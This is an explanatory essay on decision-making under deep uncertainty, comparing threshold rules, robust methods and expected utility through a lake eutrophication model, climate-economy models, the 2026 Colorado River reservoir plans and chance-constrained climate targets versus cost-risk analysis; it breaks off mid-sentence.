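When phosphorus from farms and sewage builds up in a lake, the water can suddenly turn cloudy and fill with algae, which ecologists call eutrophication. A threshold rule suits this problem because much of the damage comes at once, and adding phosphorus never makes that damage less likely. But the people who pollute a lake rarely know how much phosphorus it can absorb before this happens. Researchers have compared threshold rules with expected utility in a simulated lake and in climate models, and the US government has used thresholds to compare plans for the Colorado River.

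### A lake with an unknown tipping point

Lempert and Collins's *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (2007) simulates a lake whose users benefit from polluting it but may trigger irreversible eutrophication. The paper compares maximizing expected utility, the precautionary principle and three robust approaches: giving up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions, satisficing over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open.

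A simple lake model shows why the damage can be permanent. Let $x_t$ be the phosphorus in the water in year $t$, $B$ the share that stays from one year to the next, and $L$ the amount people add each year. Then

$$x_{t+1}=Bx_t+L+\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x_t<C\\ r & \text{if } x_t\ge C\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is the critical level and $r$ is the extra phosphorus that the lake bed releases each year once the water reaches it. Suppose $B$ is 0.5, $C$ is 50 tonnes and $r$ is 40 tonnes. If people add 20 tonnes a year, the lake settles at 40 tonnes and stays clear. If they add 26, it eventually passes 50 and the lake bed starts releasing phosphorus. Even if they then stopped polluting altogether, the lake would settle at 80 tonnes and never recover.

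Suppose a town that doesn't know $C$ has to choose among three pollution limits, which bring benefits of 20, 50 and 70 points. Eutrophication subtracts 100 points. The town has a best guess about the risk, but some of its scientists defend a more pessimistic estimate.

| Limit | Risk, best guess | Expected value, best guess | Risk, pessimistic | Expected value, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
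| Low | 0% | 20 | 0% | 20 |
| Medium | 5% | 45 | 20% | 30 |
| High | 15% | 55 | 70% | 0 |

Someone who maximizes expected value using the best guess chooses High, while someone who refuses any risk of irreversible damage chooses Low. Medium is a robust compromise, because it is worth 10 points less than High on the best guess but 30 more on the pessimistic estimate. It is also the only limit worth at least 25 on both estimates, so a satisficer with that threshold chooses it. High is the most likely to ruin the lake permanently, so anyone who wants to keep options open has a reason to avoid it.

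In the simulated lake, Lempert and Collins found that their three robust approaches led to similar strategies. They think these approaches keep the spirit of the precautionary principle while fixing some of its faults. In the town's case, one such fault is that the principle ignores what is lost by being cautious. Low is 25 points worse than Medium on the best guess and 10 points worse even on the pessimistic estimate.

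They also concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough policies to choose from. The town's choice illustrates both conditions. High has the highest overall expected value if the town gives the pessimistic estimate less than 25% of the weight, and Medium does if the town gives it more. If Medium were not available, switching from High to Low would lose 35 points on the best guess and gain only 20 on the pessimistic estimate, so Low would be better only if the pessimistic estimate had more than about 64% of the weight.

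So whether the robust choice did better depends on the probabilities used to score it. High wins by definition for someone who trusts the best guess, while Medium wins for someone who gives both estimates equal weight, though that person could also have found Medium by maximizing expected value. The comparison is partly about which probabilities to use, which a simulation can't determine.

Maximizing expected utility can work badly when a lake's threshold is unknown. Uncertain Futures' *The Lake Problem*, a summary of research on these models, describes a 2003 study by Garry Peterson, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock in which people who maximize expected utility periodically cause the lake to collapse. This can happen when years of clear water make managers more confident that the lake is safe, so they allow more pollution until it collapses. But managers who follow a threshold rule would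 make the same mistake if they used the same overconfident estimates.

### Better worst cases in a climate-economy model

In *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (2012), McInerney, Lempert and Keller started with DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the world economy. In DICE, spending on emission cuts lowers consumption now but reduces damage later. They added a possible threshold at which the climate changes abruptly, uncertainty about the model's inputs and structure, and the chance to learn over time.

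They define robustness as trading a small loss of expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. Unlike robust satisficing, this definition doesn't require a threshold. They compared expected utility with two criteria from finance that give the worst cases more weight. "Limited Degree of Confidence" takes a weighted average of expected utility and performance in the worst cases. "Safety First" maximizes expected utility subject to a floor on performance in the worst cases, so it works like a chance constraint that also takes into account how bad a failure is.

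Both criteria can be applied to the town's three limits using the best guess. In the worst 10% of cases, Low yields 20 points, Medium averages 0 (−50 in half of those cases and 50 in the other half) and High yields −30. If the overall average and the worst 10% get equal weight, Low scores 20, Medium 22.5 and High 12.5. If the overall average gets 80% of the weight, High scores highest, with 38 points to Medium's 36. Medium is the choice under Safety First with a floor of −10, because High is unacceptable and Medium has a higher overall average than Low.

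The definition of "worst cases" matters as much as the weight. In the worst 5% of cases, Medium yields −50 and High yields −30, because the lake collapses under both but High earns more before the collapse. By this measure, High looks safer than Medium, although it is three times as likely to ruin the lake.

In the climate model, McInerney and colleagues found that both criteria can identify strategies that are more robust than the one that maximizes expected utility, and that these strategies spend more on emission cuts in the near term. Greater robustness is expected from criteria that reward good worst cases. The more useful finding is that planners can apply these criteria in a complicated model, and that doing so changes what they should do now. The robust strategies still can't have a higher expected utility, on the model's probabilities, than the strategy that maximizes it. Like expected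 utility, both criteria need probabilities, because the worst 10% of cases can't be identified without them.

### RDM and info-gap theory on the same problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, used robust decision making and info-gap theory to evaluate the same emission paths. The climate in their study may also have a threshold, and policymakers may learn about it in time to respond. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations.

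Info-gap theory starts from a best estimate and works outwards, while RDM covers a wide range of futures from the beginning. Hall and colleagues add that the methods differ in how they handle imprecise probabilities and how they treat gains and losses. Info-gap theory, for example, has a separate measure of how favorable an error would have to be to produce a windfall.

A single tipping point can make the two methods agree, as it would for the sea wall. Any lake that survives the town's High limit also survives the Medium limit, so Medium is at least as robust by either method. Hall and colleagues did not say which method was better. Agreement between the methods isn't evidence that either is right, because both used the same account of the climate.

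### Scoring plans for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. Its two main reservoirs are Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. The main agreements on how to run them expire in 2026, after a drought that began in 2000. By August 2026 the two reservoirs together held 12.5 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), according to the Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026). That was their lowest combined storage since before Lake Powell began to fill in 1963.

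The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, published a draft comparison of new plans in January 2026 and a final one in July. It had invested in better predictions of river flow since 2004, with limited success, and had worked with RAND on methods for deep uncertainty since a 2012 study of the basin. The Bureau's *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) attributes some of the failure to protect the reservoirs to earlier planners' reliance on probabilistic projections. But projections can fail because the probabilities are wrong, for example if they assume that the future will be as wet as the past. That would be a stronger reason to correct the probabilities than to give up on them.

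The bureau's planning model simulates the river month by month. Given a set of operating rules and a "trace", one possible sequence of future river flows, it calculates reservoir levels, dam releases and downstream flows. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes how the bureau ran every plan through the same 400 traces, which it grouped into several ensembles. A plan's score is the percentage of traces in which it keeps a reservoir above a given level as often as required. The bureau also looked for the average river flow below which each plan was likely to fail.

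The most important water levels depend on the design of the dams, as the Bureau of Reclamation's *Hydrologic Resources* (2026) explains. When Lake Powell is below 3,490 feet above sea level, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that limit the flow and may be damaged. The threshold of 3,500 feet leaves a ten-foot margin. At Lake Mead, Hoover Dam stops generating electricity below 950 feet, so the bureau used 975 feet for its comparison. Below 895 feet, known as dead pool, no water can pass Hoover Dam.

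The plans differ mainly in how much water they release from Lake Powell and how much they cut deliveries downstream:

- **No Action** resembles the rules from before 2007, with planned cuts of at most 0.6 million acre-feet a year.
- **Basic Coordination** could go ahead without new agreements among water users. Its cuts reach 1.48 million.
- **Enhanced Coordination** draws on ideas from tribes, federal agencies and others. It cuts everyone's deliveries by the same proportion, up to a total of 3.0 million.
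- **Maximum Operational Flexibility** is based on a proposal from conservation groups. It starts cutting while the reservoirs are still 80% full and can cut up to 4.0 million.
- **Supply Driven** bases releases from Lake Powell mainly on 65% of the river's average natural flow over three years. It has cuts of up to 2.1 million and comes in two versions, one that shares them by legal priority and one that shares them proportionally.
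- **Representative Preferred**, which the bureau added after the draft, is a stand-in for the government's preferred approach, with cuts of up to 3.6 million.

The percentages below are for 2027 to 2039. "Emergency cuts" are the large reductions that become unavoidable when Lake Mead is near dead pool. The last column gives the median planned cut in critically dry conditions, in millions of acre-feet a year. The normal total for Arizona, California, Nevada and Mexico is 9.0 million.

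| Plan | Powell always above 3,500 feet | Mead always above 975 feet | No emergency cuts | Planned cut when critically dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Action | 4% | 32% | 41% | 0.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 19% | 62% | 68% | 1.5 |
| Supply Driven, by priority | 35% | 69% | 77% | 2.0 |
| Supply Driven, proportional | 35% | 81% | 88% | 1.9 |
| Representative Preferred | 58% | 72% | 95% | 2.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 81% | 74% | 88% | 3.0 |
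| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 94% | 77% | 94% | 3.1 |

A different plan does best in each of the three percentage columns: Maximum Operational Flexibility for Lake Powell, the proportional version of Supply Driven for Lake Mead, and Representative Preferred for avoiding emergency cuts. The plans that protect Lake Powell best also cut deliveries the most. In critically dry conditions, No Action leaves users with less water than its small planned cut suggests, because it also brings a median emergency cut of 1.5 million acre-feet.

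The total also doesn't show how the cuts are divided among the states, so two states could agree on every score for the reservoirs and still want different plans. In critically dry conditions, Enhanced Coordination cuts the normal supplies of Arizona and California by a third each. Maximum Operational Flexibility cuts a similar total, but the median cut is about 59% of Arizona's share and 17% of California's. Under Basic Coordination, Arizona loses 41% and California loses nothing.

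Every plan fails if the river is dry enough. The river's natural flow averaged 11.8 million acre-feet a year from 2012 to 2021, the driest ten years on record. The Bureau of Reclamation estimates that even the most protective plan would probably let Lake Powell fall below 3,500 feet at least once in the next ten years if the average flow were 8.1 million or less, about 31% below the 2012 to 2021 average. At Lake Mead, every plan would probably fail at 9.7 million or less. In futures with an average below 10 million, Lake Mead is below 975 feet in 49% of months under Representative Preferred, 56% under Maximum Operational Flexibility and 59% under Enhanced Coordination.

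### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

A small change in the threshold can reverse the ranking. In its sediment analysis, the bureau calculated the share of futures in which Lake Powell would meet a minimum elevation in April or November of every year. With a minimum of 3,500 feet, Maximum Operational Flexibility succeeds in 97% of futures and Enhanced Coordination in 88%. With a minimum of 3,523 feet, which the bureau gives as the reservoir's historical low, Enhanced Coordination succeeds in 29% and Maximum Operational Flexibility in 24%. Representative Preferred falls from 60% to 14%.

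The design of the plans probably explains part of this reversal. Under Maximum Operational Flexibility, once Lake Powell falls to 3,510 feet, the dam releases only as much water as flows in. This works very well for keeping the lake above 3,500 feet but does nothing to keep it above 3,523. When planners design a policy around a particular threshold, its score there may be a poor guide to how it performs a few feet higher.

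The required success rate also matters. Suppose a planner requires Lake Mead to stay above 975 feet in at least 70% of futures, sets a similar requirement for Lake Powell at 3,500 feet, and chooses the plan that meets both with the smallest median cut in critically dry conditions. The two requirements work like chance constraints, except that they use shares of futures instead of probabilities.

| Share of futures required at Lake Powell | Plan chosen | Planned cut when critically dry |
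|---|---|---|
| 30% | Supply Driven, proportional | 1.9 |
| 50% | Representative Preferred | 2.1 |
| 60% | Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 |
| 90% | Maximum Operational Flexibility | 3.1 |

Raising the requirement from 50% to 60% increases the cut by 0.9 million acre-feet a year, while raising it from 60% to 90% adds only 0.1 million. A planner who looked only at the plan chosen at 60% would not know about either difference.

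The ranking of plans can also change with the futures included and with whether the measure counts futures or months. At Lake Mead, Representative Preferred does slightly worse than Enhanced Coordination and Maximum Operational Flexibility when the measure is the share of all 400 futures in which the reservoir never falls below 975 feet. But in critically dry futures, it keeps the reservoir above that level in the largest share of months.

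The ranking of Basic Coordination and Supply Driven at Lake Powell also depends on the measure used. Supply Driven keeps the reservoir above 3,500 feet in 35% of futures, compared with 19% for Basic Coordination. But the bureau estimates that Basic Coordination becomes vulnerable at a lower average flow, 11.9 million acre-feet compared with 12.5 million for Supply Driven. The estimates cover ten years and the percentages thirteen, which may account for some of the difference. An average flow also doesn't show whether the dry years are consecutive.

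McPhail and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, offer a general explanation for such disagreements. To measure robustness, an analyst must choose whether to use performance itself or regret, which futures to count, and how to combine the results into one number. Different measures tend to give the same ranking when one option is better than another by a similar amount in every future. They are more likely to disagree when each option is better in some futures and the measures emphasize different ones. McPhail and colleagues tested this explanation on water supply in Adelaide, the management of an Italian lake and flood protection on a hypothetical stretch of the Rhine, and the results supported it.

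In the Colorado comparison, No Action is worse than the other plans on every reservoir measure in the table, so the choice of measure hardly matters for rejecting it. A planner can use the scores with some confidence to rule out bad plans like this. The ranking of the more protective plans depends much more on which measure is used, so there is less reason to trust it.

Only futures in which one plan succeeds and the other fails can affect which plan has the higher score. If both plans fail in every future with an average flow below 8 million acre-feet, adding 100 such futures will lower both scores but leave the same plan ahead. Except in comparisons with No Action, the futures that separate two plans at Lake Powell mostly have average flows between about 8 and 12.5 million acre-feet, so the comparison depends heavily on how many of the 400 traces fall in that range.

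The Bureau of Reclamation also tested some of its other assumptions. Its *Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) examines how different levels of demand in the upstream states affect the robustness of both reservoirs. If those states use more water, less reaches Lake Powell, and a plan may fail at a higher natural flow than it otherwise would. *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) lists separate tests of deliveries to Mexico and of the percentage in the Supply Driven formula among its appendices.

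Another test removed the assumption that users would save water voluntarily and store it in the reservoirs. Without these savings, the median planned cut rises under Representative Preferred and falls slightly under Supply Driven. The cuts the model predicts for the government's preferred approach therefore depend partly on how much water users choose to save, which river-flow data can't show.

### The decision in August 2026

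The seven states failed to agree on a long-term plan. On August 21, 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum approved a framework for 2027 to 2036 under which the government expects to issue new operating rules every two years. The framework allows annual releases from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet and planned cuts to the three downstream states of up to 3.0 million. The government must consult the parties about further action if it expects Lake Powell to fall below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000.

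The rules for 2027 and 2028 use less than half of the permitted cuts. Western Water's *The Decision* (2026) lists cuts of 760,000 acre-feet for Arizona, 440,000 for California and 50,000 for Nevada, a total of 1.25 million. Three weeks earlier, Snider's *Interior advances Colorado River plan with ‘draconian’ cuts for Arizona* (2026) reported that the government's approach was cautious but might still lead to a legal fight.

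The government did not choose the plan with the highest score at Lake Powell. The Bureau of Reclamation argues that the preferred approach balances protection of the dams against harm to water users. In critically dry conditions, its median planned cut is 1.0 million acre-feet smaller than under Maximum Operational Flexibility, but it keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in 58% of futures, compared with 94% under Maximum Operational Flexibility. Deciding whether that trade is worthwhile takes a judgment that the scores alone don't provide. An expected-value analysis would have required the government to price lost water and damaged dams and to assign probabilities to the 400 futures.

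Even the 58% comes from modelling assumptions that approximate the rules the government might adopt over the decade, so it doesn't apply directly to what the government approved. The Department of the Interior declined to adopt the cuts in those assumptions, and the real rules could be more or less protective. The government can also change the rules every two years as the river changes, which gives it a chance to correct mistakes.

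### Why thresholds were useful on the Colorado

Thresholds were useful here partly because some of them mark real changes in what the dams can do. Glen Canyon Dam, for example, stops producing electricity when Lake Powell falls to near 3,490 feet. But according to ENR, a construction trade publication, the dam's power output falls substantially while the reservoir is still hundreds of feet above that level. The value of water in Lake Powell therefore resembles ordinary utility with a jump near 3,490 feet, and a planner who counted only whether the reservoir stayed above 3,500 feet would ignore much of the loss in output.

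Other thresholds depend more on judgement. The bureau's standards for acceptable performance draw on experts' advice, the severity of failure, past conditions and what people could reasonably expect if current operations continued. The standard for salt in the river below Hoover Dam, for example, is less than 723 milligrams per litre in every year. Every plan meets it in at least 90% of futures, so it doesn't help much in choosing among them.

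The planners also had more than a century of river records and a model the bureau already used for long-term planning. They could test a proposed rule in hundreds of simulated futures before using it on the river. This gave them a large advantage over people working on problems for which nobody has a credible model of how an action leads to success or failure. The bureau put a tool online that let outsiders design their own operating strategies.

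Separate thresholds let people with different aims use the same analysis. A power company can look at the level of Lake Powell, a farmer in Arizona at cuts to deliveries, and a biologist at water temperature. None of them has to accept someone else's way of combining these results into a single value. This makes the disagreement easier to see but doesn't resolve it, and four years of talks among the states ended without an agreement.

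The bureau introduced its method because it could not assign probabilities with confidence, yet in its summary it takes a higher percentage to mean that Lake Powell is "more likely" to stay above the level at which power generation stops. It also calls the preferred approach "reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable" over the next ten years, because the river has never been dry enough for long enough to make it fail. That is a judgement about probability based on past flows, but the bureau expects 2017 to 2026 to become the driest ten years on record, at about 11.5 million acre-feet a year. A further fall of 12%, to about 10.1 million, would make the preferred approach vulnerable at Lake Powell.

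## Climate targets and the value of new information

Many climate plans aim for at least a 66% chance of keeping global warming below 2 °C, which is a chance constraint. These plans have to work for a long time, and scientists may meanwhile learn a great deal about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. If planners hold to the constraint whatever scientists discover, better information can leave them worse off.

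### How the 66% target works

The main uncertainty is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Nobody knows it exactly, so each path for future emissions leads to a range of possible temperatures. Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) argue in *Climate Targets under Uncertainty* that keeping the whole range below 2 °C would be very costly or impossible, so the target needs a probability. The planner then looks for the cheapest emissions path that meets it:

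$$\min_E\; C(E)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P\big(T_{\max}(E,\theta)>2\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}\big)\le Q$$

$E$ is the emissions path, $C$ is the cost of cutting emissions, $\theta$ is climate sensitivity, $T_{\max}$ is the highest temperature reached, and $Q$ is the largest acceptable risk of exceeding the temperature target, here 34%.

The 66% comes from the word "likely". Held (2020) explains in *Cost Risk Analysis* that analysts interpreted the 2 °C target that UN negotiators adopted in 2010 as requiring that success be likely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%.

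In cost-benefit analysis, the planner estimates the damage at every temperature, adds the cost of cutting emissions, and chooses the path with the best expected result. Warming of 1.9 °C then counts as worse than 1.5 °C, and 4 °C as much worse than 2.1 °C. Neither difference matters under the chance constraint, which considers only whether warming stays below 2 °C.

The constraint also requires one plan for all possible climates. Gasser, Rezai and colleagues (2026), in *Negative emissions to mitigate Earth system risks*, simulated 600 equally likely versions of the climate system. They compared a single plan that must meet the target in a chosen share of them with plans tailored to each version. For an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, the single plan reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions 35 years earlier than the median tailored plan, and its 2030 carbon price is 64% higher. For 2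 °C, the differences are only three years and 8%.

### Why use a target instead of pricing the damage

Cost-benefit studies disagree widely about how much warming to allow. *Beyond Cost-risk Analysis* (Avakumović, 2025) contrasts three of them. William Nordhaus found that the best policy would let warming reach about 3 °C by 2100. Hänsel and colleagues used the same model with different damage estimates and a better account of the climate, and got close to 2 °C. Martin Weitzman thought the chance of extreme warming justified ending emissions almost at once.

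The disagreement continues in newer work. *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (2022) estimates that meeting the 2 °C target would cost just under 4% of world output in 2100, and that meeting the 1.5 °C target would cost over 5.5%. It concludes that the targets pass a cost-benefit test only with a low discount rate and high aversion to risk. But when Gasser and colleagues run a cost-benefit analysis with updated damage estimates, warming peaks at about 1.5 °C.

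A damage function converts each temperature into a monetary loss, so it has to assign a value to damage that has no market price, including deaths, extinct species and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Critics cited by Schmidt and colleagues say that combining all this into one figure hides ethical choices from the people who should be making them.

Possible catastrophes are a further problem for expected value calculations. Weitzman showed that if very high climate sensitivities are not improbable enough, the expected loss from emissions can be infinite, and maximizing expected value then requires the greatest possible cuts. A target lets governments take precautions without putting a price on such outcomes. According to Held, the 2 °C target is based on the range of natural temperatures in which humankind developed, which extends to about 1.5 °C of warming. The limit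 is set higher, at 2 °C, out of some faith in modern societies' ability to adapt.

A target may also be easier to agree on. Once governments have chosen one, analysts can work out the cheapest way to meet it, and governments can decide whether they are willing to pay. The IPCC's 2014 report drew on about 1,000 scenarios of this kind and concluded that meeting the 2 °C target would reduce annual consumption growth by 0.06 percentage points, relative to a baseline of between 1.6% and 3%. After 85 years, consumption would be about 5% lower than without the target, but the economy would still have more than tripled. People can agree that this is worth paying even if they disagree about how much harm 3 °C of warming would do.

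People who set a climate target still have to judge how harmful warming is, because their choice between 2 °C and 2.5 °C, or between a 66% and a 90% chance of staying below the limit, depends on that judgement. The form of the target matters too. *The welfare properties of climate targets* compares limits on temperature, on cumulative emissions and on the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. For scenarios that reach 1.5 °C in 2100, a limit on cumulative emissions gives the highest welfare of the three.

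### How learning can make the planner worse off

Suppose climate sensitivity is either low, with probability 2/3, or high, with probability 1/3. The planner has three options and needs at least a 2/3 chance of meeting the target.

| Option | Cost | If sensitivity is low | If sensitivity is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | Misses the target | Misses the target |
| Moderate cuts | 1 | Meets the target | Misses the target |
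| Deep cuts | 10 | Meets the target | Meets the target |

Without further information, the planner chooses moderate cuts, which have exactly a 2/3 chance of success and cost 1. Now suppose scientists discover the true sensitivity before the planner chooses. If it is low, moderate cuts are certain to succeed, so the planner still pays 1. If it is high, moderate cuts are certain to fail, and only deep cuts satisfy the constraint. The expected cost is therefore

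$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times 10=4$$

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. Here it is 1 − 4 = −3, so the planner would pay up to 3 to stop the scientists from reporting their result. Learning the result also raises the chance of meeting the target from 2/3 to certainty, but this improvement doesn't add to the calculated value, because under the rule only costs count once the constraint is satisfied.

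This behaviour violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, under which a preference between two lotteries doesn't change when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third lottery. If sensitivity is known to be high, the planner must prefer meeting the target at a cost of 10 to missing it at a cost of 1. Suppose one lottery gives a 1/3 chance of the first outcome, another gives a 1/3 chance of the second, and both give a 2/3 chance of meeting the target at a cost of 1. Both lotteries satisfy the constraint, so the planner prefers the second, which costs 1 instead of an expected 4.

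Blau noticed in 1974 that a chance constraint can make information harmful. Charnes and Cooper disputed details of the argument, but LaValle confirmed it in 1986. Schmidt and colleagues brought it into the climate debate with an example in which three climate sensitivities are equally likely and the planner must have at least a 50% chance of meeting the target. Without learning, the planner chooses a middle policy that meets the target for the lower two sensitivities. With learning, the planner can save money if sensitivity turns out to be lowest but has to spend more if it is highest. If the three policies cost 1, 4 and 12, learning raises the expected cost from 4 to about 5.7. If the strictest policy costs only 6, learning lowers the expected cost to about 3.7. So a chance constraint makes information harmful only when the cost of cuts rises steeply enough.

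One repair is to apply the requirement to the chance of success averaged over everything the planner might learn. In the two-sensitivity case, the planner could then make moderate cuts if sensitivity is low and none if it is high. The overall chance of success is still 2/3, the expected cost is 2/3, and information is worth +1/3. But the planner then does nothing on learning that the climate is dangerous. Schmidt and colleagues reject this, since the success that cuts would have brought at low sensitivity is a poor reason to stop cutting emissions when sensitivity is high.

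Held mentions another reply, from an anonymous reviewer, that people who plan for a fixed target have left the benefits of a cooler climate out of the calculation, so perhaps they shouldn't ask what information is worth. This explains the negative value well, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on satellites and climate research.

Planners could also assume that nobody will learn anything important in time. Gasser and colleagues make this assumption, partly because the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity has narrowed little over six reports. They add that any model of learning needs arbitrary assumptions about what scientists will discover and when, and that learning would have to be very fast to affect the carbon price in 2030. These are good reasons to use a chance constraint for the next decade or so, but they are weaker for later decades, because Gasser and colleagues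 accept that learning would affect long-term plans.

### Cost-risk analysis

Schmidt and colleagues propose replacing the constraint with a penalty for the risk of crossing the line, and call this cost-risk analysis. The planner chooses the emissions path that minimizes

$$C(E)+\lambda\,P\big(T_{\max}(E,\theta)>2\,^{\circ}\mathrm{C}\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for certain overshoot, in the same units as cost. This is expected utility with a jump at the threshold, so information can't have a negative value, because the planner is always free to ignore it and do what they would have done anyway.

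With a penalty of 12, moderate cuts have an expected cost of 1 + 12 × 1/3 = 5 without learning. Deep cuts cost 10 and making no cuts costs 12, so the planner chooses moderate cuts, as before. With learning, the planner makes moderate cuts if sensitivity is low, at a cost of 1. If it is high, deep cuts cost 10 and moderate cuts cost 13 including the penalty, so the planner makes deep cuts. These are the same actions as under the constraint, and the expected cost is again 4. But the cost without learning is now 5 instead of 1, so information is worth 5 − 4 = +1.

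The size of the penalty affects both what the planner does with information and how much it is worth:

| Penalty | Choice without learning | Total cost without learning | Choice if sensitivity is high | Expected total with learning | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Moderate cuts | 3.67 | No cuts | 3.33 | 0.33 |
| 12 | Moderate cuts | 5 | Deep cuts | 4 | 1 |
| 24 | Moderate cuts | 9 | Deep cuts | 4 | 5 |
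| 30 | Deep cuts | 10 | Deep cuts | 4 | 6 |

The first row shows a fault in the original version. If the penalty is 8 and sensitivity is high, avoiding overshoot costs more than the penalty, and moderate cuts would cost 1 without preventing overshoot. The planner therefore makes no emissions cuts, just as a firm that is certain to miss its threshold has no reason to limit its losses.

Neubersch and colleagues addressed this in 2014 by making the penalty grow with the amount of overshoot. Suppose high sensitivity would push temperatures 2 °C above the target without cuts and 1 °C above it with moderate cuts. With a penalty of 8 per degree, the totals are 16 for no cuts, 9 for moderate cuts and 10 for deep cuts. The planner now makes moderate cuts instead of giving up on cuts.

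The principle behind this change, which Held states formally, is that a planner who can no longer reach the best emissions total should choose the nearest one still within reach. For this to hold whatever the costs of cutting emissions, each extra tonne emitted must add at least as much to the penalty as the one before. Held uses a penalty that rises linearly above 2 °C because it is the least alarmist penalty that meets this condition. The principle assumes that 2 °C is a precautionary limit, not a natural tipping point. If crossing it permanently destroyed something, there might be less reason to limit warming afterwards.

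### What information is worth in full models

To apply cost-risk analysis to a full model, researchers need a value for the penalty. They usually choose the value at which the model just meets the target with a given probability, such as 66%, when the planner in the model expects to learn nothing. They then keep the penalty fixed and let the planner learn the true climate sensitivity.

*Temperature targets revisited under climate sensitivity uncertainty* (Neubersch, Roth and Held, 2015) summarizes results from MIND, a model of economic growth and energy investment, showing that knowing exactly how the climate responds to carbon dioxide could cut the cost of the 2 °C target by up to a third, or hundreds of billions of euros a year. Held adds that this knowledge would reduce the total welfare loss from climate change by about a quarter, and suggests that governments may be spending too little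 on climate research.

These figures are for perfect information that arrives immediately, so they are an upper limit on the value of real research. They also depend on the penalty. In *Cost-Risk Analysis Reconsidered*, Khabbazan (2022) used a probabilistic version of DICE, the model that McInerney and colleagues used to compare decision rules. Information that arrives between 2020 and 2060 is worth a great deal under the standard method or an ordinary damage function. But Khabbazan argues that the standard method adds an unnecessary welfare loss, and under a revised version the value of information is negligible.

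In the two-sensitivity case, for example, penalties of 8, 12 and 24 all lead to moderate cuts today and a 2/3 chance of success, but the value of information ranges from 0.33 to 5. In a model where emissions can vary continuously, matching the target fixes the size of the penalty only after the researcher has chosen its shape. So although cost-risk analysis guarantees that information won't have a negative value, it doesn't reliably estimate how large the value is.

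*Uncertainty and Learning in Global Climate Analysis*, a thesis that reprints the 2011 article, examines how expecting to learn about a threshold for severe and irreversible climate damage affects what a planner should do now. The expectation changes the best current policy only if the information will arrive within a narrow window of time. In that case, extra emissions cuts today keep open the option of staying below the threshold, and almost all of the information's value depends on making them. If the information will arrive earlier, the planner can wait for it and still react in time.

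### When nobody can meet the target

If no plan satisfies a chance constraint, the planner's problem has no solution. The constraint gives the planner no reason to get as close as possible, or even to prefer a 60% chance of meeting the target to a 10% chance.

This can happen because of learning. Suppose that even deep cuts can't meet the target if sensitivity is high. Moderate cuts satisfy the constraint before anyone learns the true sensitivity, but if it turns out to be high, no plan does. Schmidt and colleagues point out that any target planners can't be certain of meeting today will become infeasible in some cases if they learn the true sensitivity. The 66% target has this problem almost by definition, since people attach a probability to a target when they can't be certain of meeting it.

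Delay has the same effect, and some targets are already infeasible. Gasser and colleagues found no way to stay below 1.5 °C with 95% confidence under their assumptions about technology. *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* describes the biggest challenge for climate policy as the fallout from missing the 1.5 °C target, perhaps later this decade, and eventually the 2 °C target.

Governments could respond by raising the temperature limit, accepting a lower probability or allowing a temporary overshoot. Each option requires a new judgement about how much safety is worth, which the target had allowed them to avoid. They may also make this judgement too readily. *Moving targets* finds that when the dangerous level of warming is uncertain, later regulators tend to relax earlier climate plans even if they have learned nothing new.

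Cost-risk analysis still ranks the remaining plans. Suppose that after years of delay, moderate cuts cost 3 and have a 50% chance of meeting the target, while deep cuts cost 12 and have a 60% chance. Neither satisfies a 66% constraint. With a penalty of 12 for missing the target, the expected totals are 3 + 6 = 9 for moderate cuts and 12 + 4.8 = 16.8 for deep cuts, so the planner makes moderate cuts. Deep cuts are better only if the penalty is above 90, because they cost 9 more and reduce the risk of missing the target by 10 percentage points.

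The drawback of cost-risk analysis is that the planner may give up a good deal of safety without any public decision to do so. Held describes a 2015 study by Roth and colleagues in which delay reduced spending on emission cuts under cost-risk analysis but increased it under a strict target. With delays until 2050, climate risk rose three- to fourfold. If the planner recalculates the penalty to keep a 66% chance of meeting the target after the delay, spending rises. Planners therefore have to say which year's penalty they are using, because only a recalculated one keeps the chance of success from falling.

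### Criticisms of the penalty

The most basic criticism is that nobody knows how large the penalty should be. Schmidt and colleagues admit that decision-makers will find it hard to say how much money a percentage point of risk is worth, but think this may still be easier than pricing every kind of climate damage. Deriving the penalty from the official target avoids the question, but assumes the governments that adopted the target understood and accepted its cost.

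The shape of the penalty is also hard to justify from evidence. Held shows that without learning or delay, any suitable shape leads to the same policy as the chance constraint, provided that temperature depends only on the total amount of carbon dioxide emitted so far. The total then determines the risk, and both methods select the cheapest way to stay within the same total. This is reassuring for anyone who relies on the IPCC's 1,000 scenarios, because cost-risk analysis supports nearly the same near-term investments. But it also means that the shape cannot be inferred from the official target, even though it affects which policy is best once there is learning.

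Very high sensitivities cause trouble here too. In Held's simplified model, warming equals $\theta E$, where $E$ is now total emissions in suitable units. If the penalty rises in a straight line above 2 °C, one more unit of emissions adds an expected penalty of

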